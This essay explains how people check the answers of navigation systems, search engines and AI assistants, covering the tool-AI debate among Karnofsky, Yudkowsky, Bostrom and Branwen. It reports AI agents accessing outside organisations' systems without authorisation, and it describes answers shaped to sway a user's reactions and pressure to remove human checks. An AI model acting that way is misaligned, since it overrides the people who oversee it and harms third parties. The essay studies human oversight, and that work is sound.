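# Keeping a person as the decision-maker: how users check the answers of navigation systems, search engines and AI assistants, and when checking fails

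## How a person stays in charge of a tool's answer

Many of the computer systems people use every day work in *tool mode*: they work out a recommendation and display it, and a person decides whether to act on it. A navigation system proposes a route, a search engine returns a list of pages, and an AI assistant writes a reply. In *agent mode*, a system works out an action and carries it out itself. The same route calculation can be used to show a driver the way in tool mode or to drive the car in agent mode. Many people consider tool mode safer because someone can notice a mistake before anything happens. How much that person can notice depends on where the mistake arises and how much of it appears on the screen.

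### One route request in six stages

In an invented example, a driver has hired a van 3.2 metres high to take a piano to St Mary's Primary School in the next town, and she thinks the caretaker who will let her in goes home at three. This is her *intention*, and it may already contain an error, because the caretaker may leave at two. No navigation system could show her this error, because it has no information about the caretaker.

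The *typed request* leaves out part of what the user wants. A van driver types "St Mary's Primary School" but not the town, the height of her van or her deadline. She can reread the request on the screen, but an omission is harder to spot than a misspelling.

The next step is *the tool's reading* of the request. The software matches her words to one entry in its list of places, and England has many schools called St Mary's. Where she hasn't given details, it assumes by default that she is driving an ordinary car, wants the fastest road and is leaving now. If it picks a school sixty miles away, she should be able to spot the error from the town's name beside the pin and the arrival time of half past four. The assumption about the car may appear only in a settings menu.

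During the *computation*, the software uses map data and traffic reports to compare the predicted travel times of possible routes, and chooses the fastest. If the map is missing a height limit, for example at a railway bridge, the error affects the route at this stage, where the driver cannot see it. The driver could find it only by checking the route against another source, such as a second map or a colleague who knows the bridge.

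The *display* reduces all this to a coloured line, a time and a distance. Even if the computation is correct, the tool can still fail if the display leaves out something the person needs. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe an example involving a fire alarm that used no AI. When Notre-Dame in Paris caught fire in April 2019, the detector worked, but the monitoring office received only a short message reading "fire", without the exact place. A guard climbed to the wrong attic, in the sacristy next door. Poor training and a manager who did not pick up the phone made matters worse, and more than thirty minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade.

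The last step is the person's *decision and action*. The driver can accept the route, choose another, correct her request or put the phone away. She can also accept the route without looking, or take a wrong turning on a good one. Once she has set off, she can check the route against what she sees on the road, such as a sign giving the height of the bridge. She must also be free to act on what she sees. Chiodo and colleagues include too little time, too little power to intervene and outside pressure among the ways human checks fail. A courier whose employer logs every departure from the route sees the same screen as the piano driver but is less free to choose another route.

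Two kinds of error recur in this chain. A *misreading* occurs when the tool answers a different request from the one the user meant, even if the user's wording caused it, as when it finds the wrong St Mary's or plans for a car when the driver has a van. A *wrong answer* occurs when the tool answers the intended request but the answer is false or unsuitable, as when it has the right school and the van's height but its map lacks the bridge's height limit. The driver can check for a misreading by comparing the answer with what she meant, but she needs some knowledge of the roads to find a wrong answer.

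Either can be a *silent error*, which nothing on the screen reveals and only deliberate checking finds. The missing bridge limit is a silent error, but the wrong town is not, because the map shows its name even if the driver never reads it.

### In the loop, or only watching

A *human in the loop* is a person who must decide before anything happens. datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data portal, gives the example of an office that handles social benefit applications. Software extracts the data, compares them with other records and drafts a decision, and an employee then decides and signs. The portal contrasts this with a *human on the loop*, who watches a system that acts by itself and intervenes if something goes wrong. For example, a bank's software blocks a suspicious payment, and an analyst can review the block and reverse it.

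The simplest way to tell them apart is by what happens if the person does nothing. The benefits application stays undecided, while the payment stays blocked. Being in the loop doesn't guarantee attention. An employee who signs every draft without reading it lets every error through.

The European Union's AI Act also separates the power to refuse an answer from the power to halt a machine. Its rule on human oversight, which the European Commission publishes as *Article 14*, covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Among other things, an overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output. The rule lists interrupting the system with a "stop" button or something similar as a separate item. A stop button is of little use to the piano driver, since a displayed route does nothing by itself. She needs to be able to see that the route is wrong and get a better one.

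Chiodo and colleagues use route planning to show how much a person in the loop's contribution can vary. In what they call trivial monitoring, the driver enters a start and a destination, receives one route, and accepts or rejects it. In an endpoint action, she chooses among several routes with labels such as "fastest" or "most fuel efficient". In an involved interaction, she types that she wants to visit a sibling, and the program asks when she is travelling, what she must bring and who is coming along, and may end by suggesting a train. The three types differ in how often the person's reply can change the result rather than just stop it. It never can in trivial monitoring, it can once in an endpoint action, and it can repeatedly in an involved interaction, with no limit fixed in advance.

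This classification comes from the theory of computation and leaves out what happens when the person does nothing, which matters in practice. It puts a driver who must approve a single route in the same class as a supervisor who can only halt a running process, because neither can alter the calculation. But if both look away, the route goes unused while the process keeps running. Chiodo and colleagues themselves point to another gap between theory and practice. Twenty yes-or-no questions are computationally equivalent to one choice from a list of about a million options, but no person could use the list.

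Engineers have long used a finer scale, with ten levels, that goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remote-controlled underwater vehicles. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2, 3 and 4 it offers all the options, a few, and one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes in time. At levels 7 to 10 it acts on its own and informs the person always, on request, when its program calls for it, or never. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applied such levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A navigation system automates nearly all of the gathering and analysis and suggests a route, but the person still drives.

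On this scale, tool mode covers the levels at which the computer only offers options. A system that acts after a person approves is in agent mode, because it carries out the action itself, but the human is still in the loop. If the system acts unless a person vetoes the action within a set time, the human is no longer in the loop, because silence counts as consent.

### What four products leave to the person

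A navigation system takes a narrow request, usually a place and a few settings, and always returns the same kind of answer, a route with an estimated time. The person has to judge whether the destination is right, whether the time is plausible, and whether the route suits circumstances the system has no data on. Some errors become obvious during the drive. A driver who meets a barrier across the road discovers the error within minutes, though they often have to take a detour. The drive does not reveal that a route took ten minutes longer than the best one, because the driver has not driven the other route to compare.

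A list of search results leaves more of the work to the user, but also gives her more information to judge by. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes the familiar process, in which a person queries the web, reads one or more of the result pages and finds the information there. The user sees several candidates, each with a title and the name of a site, and decides which to read. She can notice if two pages disagree. However, the order of the list is already a recommendation, and she can't tell from the list whether the search engine failed to find a page.

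An *answer engine* is a search tool or assistant that writes one answer from several sources instead of listing pages. Sadeddine and colleagues explain that the usual method is *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the software retrieves documents that match the query, adds them to a language model's input, and has the model write its answer from them. The software thus chooses, reads and reconciles the pages for the user, who receives a single text, perhaps with links. If she asks whether the bridge on Mill Lane is open and the answer concerns a Mill Lane in another county, the text may read as smoothly as a correct one. It may also confidently state one claim where its sources contradicted each other. Many questions have no equivalent of the barrier across the road that shows a driver the route is closed, so someone who asks when a treaty took effect and gets the wrong year may repeat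 it for decades.

An assistant that acts also takes over the last stage. Told to get a piano to St Mary's by three, it might compare removal firms, book one and pay. The person then uses her judgement mostly beforehand, when she words the instruction and decides what the assistant may do, and afterwards, when she sees what it did. If the assistant must ask before it pays, she also decides whether that step goes ahead. But she approves only a summary, perhaps a firm, a time and a price, which may not show which St Mary's school the assistant chose. The same product may only describe removal firms in the morning and then book one in the afternoon, so users cannot tell from its name who decides.

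### Four outcomes

A user of any of these tools can accept or reject an answer, and the answer can be right or wrong. An answer also counts as wrong if the tool misread the request, for example by giving a correct route to a different school from the one the user meant. The table shows the four combinations, with invented counts for 1,000 questions that each have one correct answer.

| Invented counts | Person accepts | Person rejects | Total |
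|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool right** | 873 (all end right) | 27 (9 end right, 18 end wrong) | 900 |
| **Tool wrong** | 60 (all end wrong) | 40 (30 end right, 10 end wrong) | 100 |

*Overreliance* means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong (60 cases in the table), and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right (27 cases). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of research on how people use AI advice, defines the terms the same way. Older writing on automation calls the two failures *misuse* and *disuse*.

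In 10 of the invented cases, the person rejects a wrong answer but replaces it with another wrong one. In 9, the person doubts a right answer, looks further and comes back to it. Two further measures therefore use the person's final answer. The *catch rate* is the share of cases with the tool wrong in which the person still ends with the right answer, here 30 out of 100, or 30 per cent. The *wrongful override rate* is the share of cases with the tool right in which the person ends with a wrong answer, here 18 out of 900, or 2 per cent. The two rates have different denominators, so neither can substitute for the other. Someone who rejected every answer and then worked each one out alone might have a high catch rate but also replace many right answers with wrong ones.

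In the table, the person corrects 30 of the tool's wrong answers and changes 18 of its right answers to wrong ones, so 912 answers end up right, compared with 900 for the tool alone. If the person would have got 800 right without the tool, the two together do better than either would alone. Researchers call this *complementarity*.

Some researchers count overreliance differently. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) starts from the answer a user gave before seeing the advice, and counts overreliance only when the user switches from a right answer to wrong advice. Keeping a right answer against wrong advice is correct self-reliance, switching from a wrong answer to right advice is correct AI reliance, and keeping a wrong answer against right advice is incorrect self-reliance. This scheme isolates what the advice changed, and it suits experiments, since Raees and Papangelis found a multi-step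 procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. It fits everyday use less well. The piano driver never planned a route of her own, so the scheme has no category for her if she follows a wrong one, even though she has overrelied in the plain sense.

Any such count also requires judging whether each answer is correct. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a language model's answer can be partly correct, or a matter of opinion. They also use the word overreliance more broadly, to include handing a system a decision that it should not have been given. The table leaves out such cases because it covers only what happens after the question has gone to the tool.

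These terms describe what people do, not how they feel about the tool. Raees and Papangelis note that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. *Automation bias*, by contrast, is one possible cause of overreliance, the tendency to let a machine's recommendation replace one's own search for evidence. The AI Act uses the term more loosely, to mean a tendency to rely or over-rely on output automatically. The narrower meaning is more useful for finding out what went wrong. For example, two drivers may end up at the same low bridge, but only the one who never glanced at the town's name shows automation bias, because the other searched two maps for a bridge limit that neither contained.

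## Why leaving the decision with a person is thought safer

Much of the debate about tool mode goes back to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2012 he published an assessment of the Singularity Institute, a research group that worried about very capable AI and hoped to make it safe by giving it the right goals. Karnofsky objected that the institute had neglected a simpler course. Developers could build an *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), software that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, and have it work like Google Maps, displaying its conclusions without acting on them.

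### Calculate and display, or calculate and execute

Google Maps, as Karnofsky described it, scores several routes on things such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change a setting and look at another. The software's task ends when it displays a route. Getting her to accept the route is not part of that task, so nothing about the task would lead the software to trick her.

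He reduced the difference between tools and agents to two short sets of instructions, and *Tools versus agents*, a later discussion of his argument, repeats them. Both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the recommended action, its likely intermediate results and other actions that scored well.

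Programmers who can separate the two steps can choose what the second one does, and Karnofsky thought nearly all existing software allowed this. One of his examples was Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, which spoke its answers on the television show *Jeopardy!* but could as easily have listed its best candidates with a score for each.

He granted that a tool may misinterpret a question, score the options badly and put the wrong one at the top, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive users on purpose. His argument depends heavily on this, because a careful reader may find signs of a plain mistake, while a deceptive answer would be worded so that careful reading didn't help.

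*Tools versus agents* gives an extreme case in which software asked to prevent human suffering proposes two plans, one to kill everyone and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. A person reading the plans would reject the first, while an agent that scored it highest would carry it out. This example is easy because the first plan's description makes the harm obvious. If a plan to cure a disease used a drug that killed one patient in a thousand, the reader could object to the deaths only if the summary mentioned them.

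Karnofsky also distinguished his tool from an *oracle*, the usual name for an AI that only answers questions. Earlier writers had mostly pictured an oracle as a system with goals of its own, which its builders either confine or design carefully to be helpful. Karnofsky's tool has no goals, so it doesn't need to be confined.

Some critics replied that general AI would come from software rewriting its own code, and that this would inevitably produce an agent. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky rejects both claims and remarks that self-improving algorithms have led to few "explosions" in software so far. He also asks how engineers could design an AI's goals by hand but be unable to replace an instruction to execute with an instruction to communicate. His question applies to software that engineers write step by step. Developers instead train modern language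 models on text, and nobody can point to the part of a model that scores actions and the part that reports them. But developers still choose whether to send the model's output to a screen or to a program that makes bookings and payments.

### The argument written as a program

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had already discussed the idea in an exchange the year before. Jaan Tallinn is a co-founder of Skype and was a major donor to the institute. Karnofsky suggested to him that anyone who could design a computer to calculate the results of possible actions could design it to report them instead of acting. He also sketched such a program, which in simplified notation runs as follows:

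```
score = build_scoring_rule(user_request)     <-- reads the request
best_action = none
best_score = lowest possible
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    if score(outcome) > best_score:
        best_score = score(outcome)
        best_action = action
report(best_action)                          <-- reports the result
```

The first line turns the user's words into a rule for scoring outcomes. Karnofsky assumed that the program would understand the user about as well as a person does. The loop then predicts the outcome of each possible action from a fixed body of data and selects the action with the highest score. The last line reports that action through an interface like that of Google Maps, which breaks the action into parts and displays predictions for different times and under different assumptions. Replacing "report" with "execute" would turn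 the program into an agent.

The piano driver's trip shows where an error can enter. Suppose there are three routes to St Mary's: 24 minutes under a low railway bridge, 31 minutes by the ring road and 38 minutes through the villages. She didn't type the height of her van, so the top line builds a rule that counts only minutes. The loop applies that rule correctly, and the bottom line displays the 24-minute route. The program doesn't display the rule itself, so she can discover what it left out only if the report includes more than the winning route, such as a note that the times assume an ordinary car. Karnofsky's tool would show her more than a single line on a map does, because it gives alternatives and conditional predictions.

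### Six premises

Spelled out, the argument that tool mode is safer rests on six premises:

1. The tool only reports, and changes nothing in the world while it works.
2. If the tool misreads the request, the misreading is visible in what it displays.
3. The user can tell a bad answer from a good one.
4. The user does check.
5. Nothing has shaped the tool to win the user's approval.
6. People keep the decision even when that is slow and costly.

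The premises about the user's check combine, so a moderate weakness in each can leave most errors unnoticed. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 per cent of wrong answers leave some sign on the screen, that the user would recognise 70 per cent of those signs if she looked, and that she looks half the time. She then notices 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28, or 28 per cent of the wrong answers. Her catch rate would probably be lower, because it counts only the cases that end with the right answer, and she can notice an error without finding the right answer. She would notice more errors than this if she tended to look harder when something was wrong.

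Karnofsky's case is mostly about what the tool is and what software developers normally build. He says much less about the user's part, perhaps because it looks easy when the tool is a road map. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, wrote a long reply that attacks several of the premises. He didn't argue that users fail to check the tool's answers, although psychologists had by then spent years studying why people accept automated advice when they could have caught the errors. He admitted that he had tried to state precisely what is gained when a human approves an AI's suggestion, and hadn't got far.

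### Finding an answer can have effects of its own

In the 2011 exchange, Tallinn objected to the premise that a tool only reports. He said the calculation itself must be safe, and gave the example of a system that turns the whole planet into computing hardware to produce or test its answer. A participant in the later online debate gave a smaller example, in which a route planner needs fresh traffic data and diverts self-driving cars to collect it, and the cars run over pedestrians.

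As a remedy, the same participant proposed confining the program to data that people have already gathered and to its own working memory. An engineer may ask it which further data would help, but the engineer decides whether to collect them. This seems adequate for a route planner. An AI assistant that searches the web or runs code while preparing a reply is not confined in this way. Whether it counts as a tool then depends on how much it can change while it works, and the user may not be able to tell that from the reply.

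Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, took the worry further in *Superintelligence* (2014). He sorted advanced AI systems into oracles, which answer questions; genies, which carry out a command and wait for the next; sovereigns, which pursue broad aims indefinitely; and tools, which he defined as systems not designed to show goal-directed behaviour. He accepted that the last description fits ordinary software, but doubted that it fits software that finds solutions by a very powerful search, because such a search keeps any solution that meets the formal test, including ones its designers never imagined.

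He illustrated this with an experiment in electronics. Researchers set a search program to find a circuit that would produce a regular oscillation, without giving it a component that such circuits normally need. The program found a circuit that oscillated. When the researchers examined it, they first thought it shouldn't work, then found that it was acting as a crude radio and amplifying signals from nearby computers in the laboratory. They discovered this because they were experts and took the circuit apart. A user who only read the output would have accepted the circuit, since the output was exactly what the researchers had asked for.

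Bostrom also feared that a strong enough search might plan as an agent does, for example by looking for ways to obtain more computing power. He suggested that it might then be better to build an agent on purpose than to let one arise by accident. One reader of the book replied that he could pause a conventional problem-solving program in the middle of its search and predict exactly its next step, though not its final result. He thought Bostrom's fear applied only to methods that can't be inspected this way, such as neural networks. His argument is somewhat reassuring about route planners but much less so about AI assistants, because language models are neural networks.

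### Reading requests and explaining answers

Yudkowsky complained that Karnofsky described the hardest parts of his program in only a few words each. Four of them had no known method: understanding what the user wants, predicting the consequences of actions, finding a good plan without examining every possible one, and explaining the result. The first matters to the premise that misreadings will be visible. If the program builds a subtly wrong scoring rule, every later step can be correct and the report can accurately explain the answer to a question the user didn't ask.

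Unlike Karnofsky's loop, a real route planner does not examine every route. Yudkowsky pointed to *A\* search*, a standard method that extends the most promising partial route first. It ranks each partial route by the time already used plus an estimate of the time remaining, and if the estimate is never too high, it finds the fastest route on the map. To speed up the search, engineers can multiply the estimate by a weight. With a weight of 1.5, the search usually finishes sooner but guarantees only a route that takes at most 1.5 times as long as the fastest. If the fastest route takes 40 minutes, the driver may get one that takes 60, and the display does not show that the search was weighted.

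The last line of the program troubled him more, because it assumes that a user can tell a bad answer from a good one. He gave the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Suppose it outputs that you must move a pawn or lose the game, and you want to know why. The full answer is a tree of billions of possible sequences of moves, each ending in a position scored by a formula. Nobody can read that, and a short summary would leave out nearly everything that produced the recommendation. His other example was a system that recommends a DNA sequence because it will produce a protein that cures cancer. People cannot confirm by reasoning alone that the chain of amino acids will fold into the predicted shape.

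The difference between the two examples helps Karnofsky's case a little. Scientists can make the protein and test it, slowly and at some expense, without following the reasoning that led to it. Bostrom similarly argued that even an untrustworthy oracle is useful for questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify. He also proposed building several oracles with somewhat different code and information, and showing people an answer only when all of them agree. Neither remedy helps a chess player with five minutes on the clock. She can take the advice or play her own move, but she learns whether the advice was good only when it is too late to use that knowledge.

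Karnofsky had more faith in interfaces than Yudkowsky did. He wrote that Google Maps doesn't think as he does, yet people use it without trouble. They also discussed the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how viewers would rate films. The winning entry blended 107 algorithms, which Yudkowsky took as a sign of how hard it already was to explain such a system's output. Karnofsky guessed that its builders had good displays for understanding its recommendations and had used them to improve it. Neither had checked. Both might have been right, since a display that helps a full-time engineer may not help a viewer choosing a film.

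Another commenter replied that real route planners have none of the problems Yudkowsky described. Their maps may be out of date or their code may contain errors, but they work in a limited domain that people understand. Engineers can have them plan trips that nobody takes and compare the results with the actual roads until they trust the map. The commenter would have started with such systems and gradually built broader ones, trusting each only after similar tests. In his view, nobody should trust a black box that turns any English request into a plan.

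This reply is sound within its limits and shows where Karnofsky's argument is strongest, but accepting it means giving up part of what he wanted. He had told Tallinn that his system need not be narrow, and that someone might ask it something as open as how to develop a superweapon. The trials that make a route planner trustworthy require many similar questions whose answers are soon known. An AI assistant may be asked about a tenancy agreement one minute and a rash the next, and often nobody finds out whether its answer was correct.

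### When the answer depends on how the user will react

Yudkowsky thought that requiring plans the user will understand, an obvious response to answers nobody can follow, would create new failures. To meet this requirement, a program must predict how each possible display will affect the user's beliefs and choose its words partly on that basis, which makes the user one of the variables in its calculations.

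In an example he adapted from a reader, a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and it replies that the patient will certainly die soon whatever he does. The patient believes it and takes his own life. The disease is gone, the cure cost nothing and the prediction came true, so the answer scores perfectly on success, cost and accuracy. Scoring answers by how much they benefit the patient wouldn't solve the problem, because a false answer would score well whenever believing it led him to do something beneficial. If answers were scored by how happy he felt, the best one might be one that persuaded him to take drugs.

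The suggested rule against predictions that come true because people believe them would also ban useful advice. For example, "Take the ring road and you will be there by three" comes true because the driver believes it and takes the ring road.

These cases undermine the premise that nothing has shaped the tool to win approval, though they involve no intent to deceive. The program in the example selects the answer with the highest score, and that score depends on what the user does after reading it.

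One participant explained that Google Maps cannot favour a route for being persuasive, because it compares roads and traffic without considering how the driver will react to the screen. Another participant suggested giving more capable systems the same property by having the program plan for an imaginary user who always does exactly as told. Persuasive wording would make no difference to the plan, since the imaginary user would obey any wording, and the program would simply show the finished plan to the real user. Yudkowsky called the idea ingenious in a certain sense, and then asked how the program would report the plan, whether it would give reasons, and whether anyone would look for differences between the obedient user and the real one. Such differences matter in practice because a treatment in forty steps may be excellent for someone who completes it and dangerous for someone who gives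 up after twelve.

Route planners' recommendations may also come to depend on how drivers react to them. A further comment described a hypothetical navigation service that sends drivers along different roads to prevent jams, records which routes they follow and adjusts its recommendations to match. The service might give a driver a 34-minute route when a 31-minute one was available, to reduce the average travel time across all drivers, and her screen would look the same as before. People's reactions influence AI assistants more directly, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their replies, which rewards whatever people tend to approve of.

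### A predictor with no stake in the result

Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists whose work on neural networks led to today's AI, and his colleagues propose a *Scientist AI* in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). They treat agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act, and argue that developers can keep the intelligence while removing as much as possible of the other two. Developers would train the system to explain observations rather than to imitate or please people.

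A Scientist AI has two parts: a world model, which produces theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. Both are meant to preserve uncertainty so that the final answer reflects it. For example, if two diagnoses explained a patient's symptoms equally well, an assistant trained to give one fluent answer might settle on either, while a Scientist AI should report that each is about equally likely. This would make some errors easier to notice, since the user would know there was another diagnosis to investigate.

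In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea, which is still at the research stage. The hard part is training the system to be as capable as competing systems without it acquiring goals in the process, a possibility that worried Bostrom.

If it succeeded, it would strengthen the premises about what the tool does and what has shaped it. It would help the user less, since they would still have to ask the right question, understand a probability and take the trouble to look. Bengio and colleagues also suggest another use, in which the predictor estimates the chance that another system's proposed action will cause harm, and software blocks the action if the chance is too high. That could prevent accidents faster than any person could, but it is no longer tool mode in the sense used here, because nobody decides on the individual case.

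### Whether people will keep the decision

Karnofsky believed that tools were the natural form of software, since programs usually make suggestions and let people choose. Yudkowsky replied that computers reallocate memory, cars adjust the fuel mixture and correct skids, and factory robots move, all without a person approving each action. Trading programs place orders far faster than anyone could approve them. He argued that people notice the software that interacts with them and overlook the rest, and that engineers leave out human advice when it doesn't help enough to justify asking for it.

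One reply was that these programs aren't agents in the worrying sense, because they follow narrow rules and don't choose actions by predicting the consequences. That may be true of a welding robot, and it is a fair reason not to fear one. But this reply defends the claim that most software is harmless by giving up the claim that a person decides. The robot welds without a person deciding anything, so such examples don't support the premise that people will keep the decision when doing so is slow and costly.

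Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI and statistics, made the fullest case against that premise in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argues on economic grounds that having a person approve each step is slow and expensive, so firms that remove the person will beat those that don't. He also argues on technical grounds that systems that can act learn better, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how to use their computing time, whereas a tool is limited to what people give it. On this view, even a developer who wanted only to build a better tool would be tempted to let it act.

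The economic argument is that the person checking the work looks more like an obstacle as the computer gets faster. It rests on Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a job can never save more time than that part took. Suppose a task needs 90 seconds of computing and 10 seconds of human checking. If the computing becomes a hundred times faster, the task takes 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 seconds. The check now takes up about 92 per cent of the total, up from 10 per cent, although the person works exactly as before, and no further improvement in the computer can bring the task below 10 seconds.

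A systems administrator described writing programs that at first only answer a question. Once a program has answered reliably for a while, he lets it act with as little input from him as possible. Long experience and many mistakes had taught him how to do this without damage, but he still got surprises. Another commenter correctly noted that a program doesn't gain this power by itself, because somebody has to grant permission each time. The premise is therefore weak because of what people choose to allow, and rules or contracts could strengthen it, with the drawback that Branwen describes.

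In response to the pressure to release agents, Karnofsky argued that conventional wisdom already holds it extremely dangerous to let a computer act in the world before one is very sure what it will do. A programmer who ignores that wisdom in the hope of gaining power is unlikely to apply a theory of safe goals, so security is needed to prevent people from launching unsafe agents. He also expected developing software as a tool to be the quicker way to get something useful. *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* reports his view that he and Tallinn disagreed more about philosophy, and about how people would probably use such an AI, than about computer science.

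He was largely wrong about how people would use AI, since the leading AI companies now sell agents as well as assistants. The harm he expected tool mode to prevent has also now occurred. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both described agents that had accessed outside organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI did so in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and Anthropic did so in a disclosure that Anadolu Agency (2026) covered in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Software that could only display text would not have harmed those organisations unless a person had carried out its suggestions.

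Even a person with poor judgment provides that protection. Someone who follows every suggestion without thinking can still carry out only so many steps in a day, and may have a colleague who asks what she is doing. The drawback is slowness, which, on Branwen's argument, leads firms to remove the person.

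## Checking that the tool understood the request

The case for tool mode depends on users being able to tell when a tool has misunderstood their request. People often misunderstand one another, but they use questions and puzzled looks to correct the mistake. A driver or searcher has only the screen, and must compare what it shows with what she meant.

A tool can misread a request because a name is ambiguous, like St Mary's, or because context is missing, like the height of the van. A typing error can also turn one valid name into another, so the software finds an exact match and detects no error. Finally, a question can contain a *false presupposition*, an untrue assumption built into its wording. "When did the bridge on Mill Lane reopen?" presupposes that the bridge closed, and any date in the reply will seem to confirm that it did.

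Most tools give some sign of how they have read a request. The pin on a map marks the destination, but a driver can tell that it is in the wrong town only if the map shows enough of the surrounding area, because a few streets seen close up look much the same anywhere. A view of the whole route shows her how far she will go and in which direction. She can also check the travel time without reading the map, if she already knows roughly how long the trip should take. Search engines that change a spelling print "Showing results for" above the results, with a link back to the words the user typed. Some assistants begin by restating the question. Users can catch a mistake from these signs only if it changes what they show. If the software plans for a car instead of a van, for example, the pin is still in the right place and the travel time may differ by only a few minutes.

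### Three drivers in the wrong town

In February 2016 Noel Santillan, a tourist from New Jersey, picked up a hire car at Iceland's main airport and set off for his hotel on Laugavegur, a street in Reykjavík about 50 kilometres away. According to *Land of the Lost* (Kushner, 2016), the booking site Expedia had misspelled the street as "Laugarvegur", and the navigation system matched that spelling to an address in Siglufjörður, a fishing village 380 kilometres north of the capital.

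After nearly an hour on the road, Santillan stopped because something seemed wrong. The device showed an arrival time of about 5.20 in the afternoon, eight hours away, so he entered the address again. He got the same result and decided to trust the device. His check failed because he had entered the same misspelled address both times. He would have found the error if he had compared the name of the town on the device with the one on his booking.

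Santillan later gave his explanation on an Icelandic travel site. He suspected that the booking site had advertised a false location to attract customers, so a hotel hours away seemed possible, and he was afraid of losing his reservation. His phone didn't work in Iceland, and he found the map on the device hard to see. He also wrote that a receptionist at the hire company had entered the address. The BBC's *Lost tourist finds fame after Iceland GPS mishap*, which relies on an Icelandic newspaper, reports that he typed it himself. If the receptionist entered it, he may never have seen which place she selected.

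In 2009 a Swedish couple bound for the island of Capri drove to Carpi, an industrial town in northern Italy, because they had swapped two letters when entering the name in their GPS. According to CIOL's *Swedish couple miss Italian isle after GPS blunder*, they found out only when they asked the tourist office how to drive to the Blue Grotto, a sea cave on Capri. Gizmodo's *Swedes Drive 400 Miles In the Opposite Direction Thanks to GPS Mistake* blames them for ignoring a 400-mile detour on the device. That is probably wrong, because Logos' *GPS Typo Leads Couple 400 Miles Off Course*, a copy of a Fox News report, says they came from Venice. Carpi is about two hours' drive from Venice, while Naples, where ferries leave for Capri, is about seven. The device would therefore have shown a much shorter journey than the right one, with no ferry, and people accept a journey that looks too short more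 easily than one that looks far too long. A town official remarked that the couple hadn't wondered why they crossed no bridge and took no boat.

Road signs can be consistent with both the intended destination and the mistaken one for a long time. In 2019 an 81-year-old man left Newcastle to see the Pope in Rome and ended up in Rom, a small town in western Germany, because he had left off the last letter. Newshub (2019), retelling a *Daily Mail* story, reports that he was 1,600 kilometres from Rome. Western Germany is on a natural route from Newcastle to Rome, so the drive may not have looked wrong until the device announced that he had arrived. A view of the whole route would have shown it ending well north of the Alps, but he may never have opened that view, since navigation systems usually switch to a close view once the car is moving.

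Newspapers print such stories because they are extreme, and they rarely report on drivers who spot the wrong town before leaving. The cases therefore show how a cue can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens. All three drivers followed a sound route to the wrong place, which is a different problem from following a bad route to the right place.

### The meaning of an invented saying

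In April 2025 people discovered that typing a made-up saying into Google, followed by the word "meaning", often produced a full explanation from AI Overviews, the written answers Google places above its search results. Brian Barrett reported in *Wired* that AI Overviews explained "You can't lick a badger twice" as a warning that nobody can fool the same person twice.

Unlike the person who made up the saying, someone who half-remembers a phrase from a film does not know that it is nonsense. No "Showing results for" line warns her, because the software has kept her words exactly as she typed them. She wanted to know what people mean by the phrase, but the software explained what it could mean if anybody used it. An ordinary list of results would have been more useful, because she could have seen that none of the pages contained the phrase. She can still check this by searching for the exact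 words in quotation marks.

*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) examines the same problem in political questions. The experiment tested language models on facts, using direct questions and loaded questions that presupposed something false. A model can reject the false presupposition or accommodate it, which means answering as though it were true. In conversation, a listener who doesn't object to a presupposition lets it into the *common ground*, the knowledge and assumptions that both speakers think they share. So if a model answers a loaded question without objecting, the user may take the answer as confirmation of her false assumption. She can guard against this by asking about the assumption first, for example by asking whether a bridge closed and then asking when it reopened.

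### Describing an illness to a chatbot

Missing context is harder to spot than a wrong town, because the user has to know which facts matter. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ordinary people do this. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about patients at home, with problems ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario could point to.

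Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK worked through up to two scenarios each, as if they had the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group produced 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

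The transcripts show where the models' advantage went. The table gives the share of cases in which each model named a relevant condition.

| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a user |
|---|---|---|
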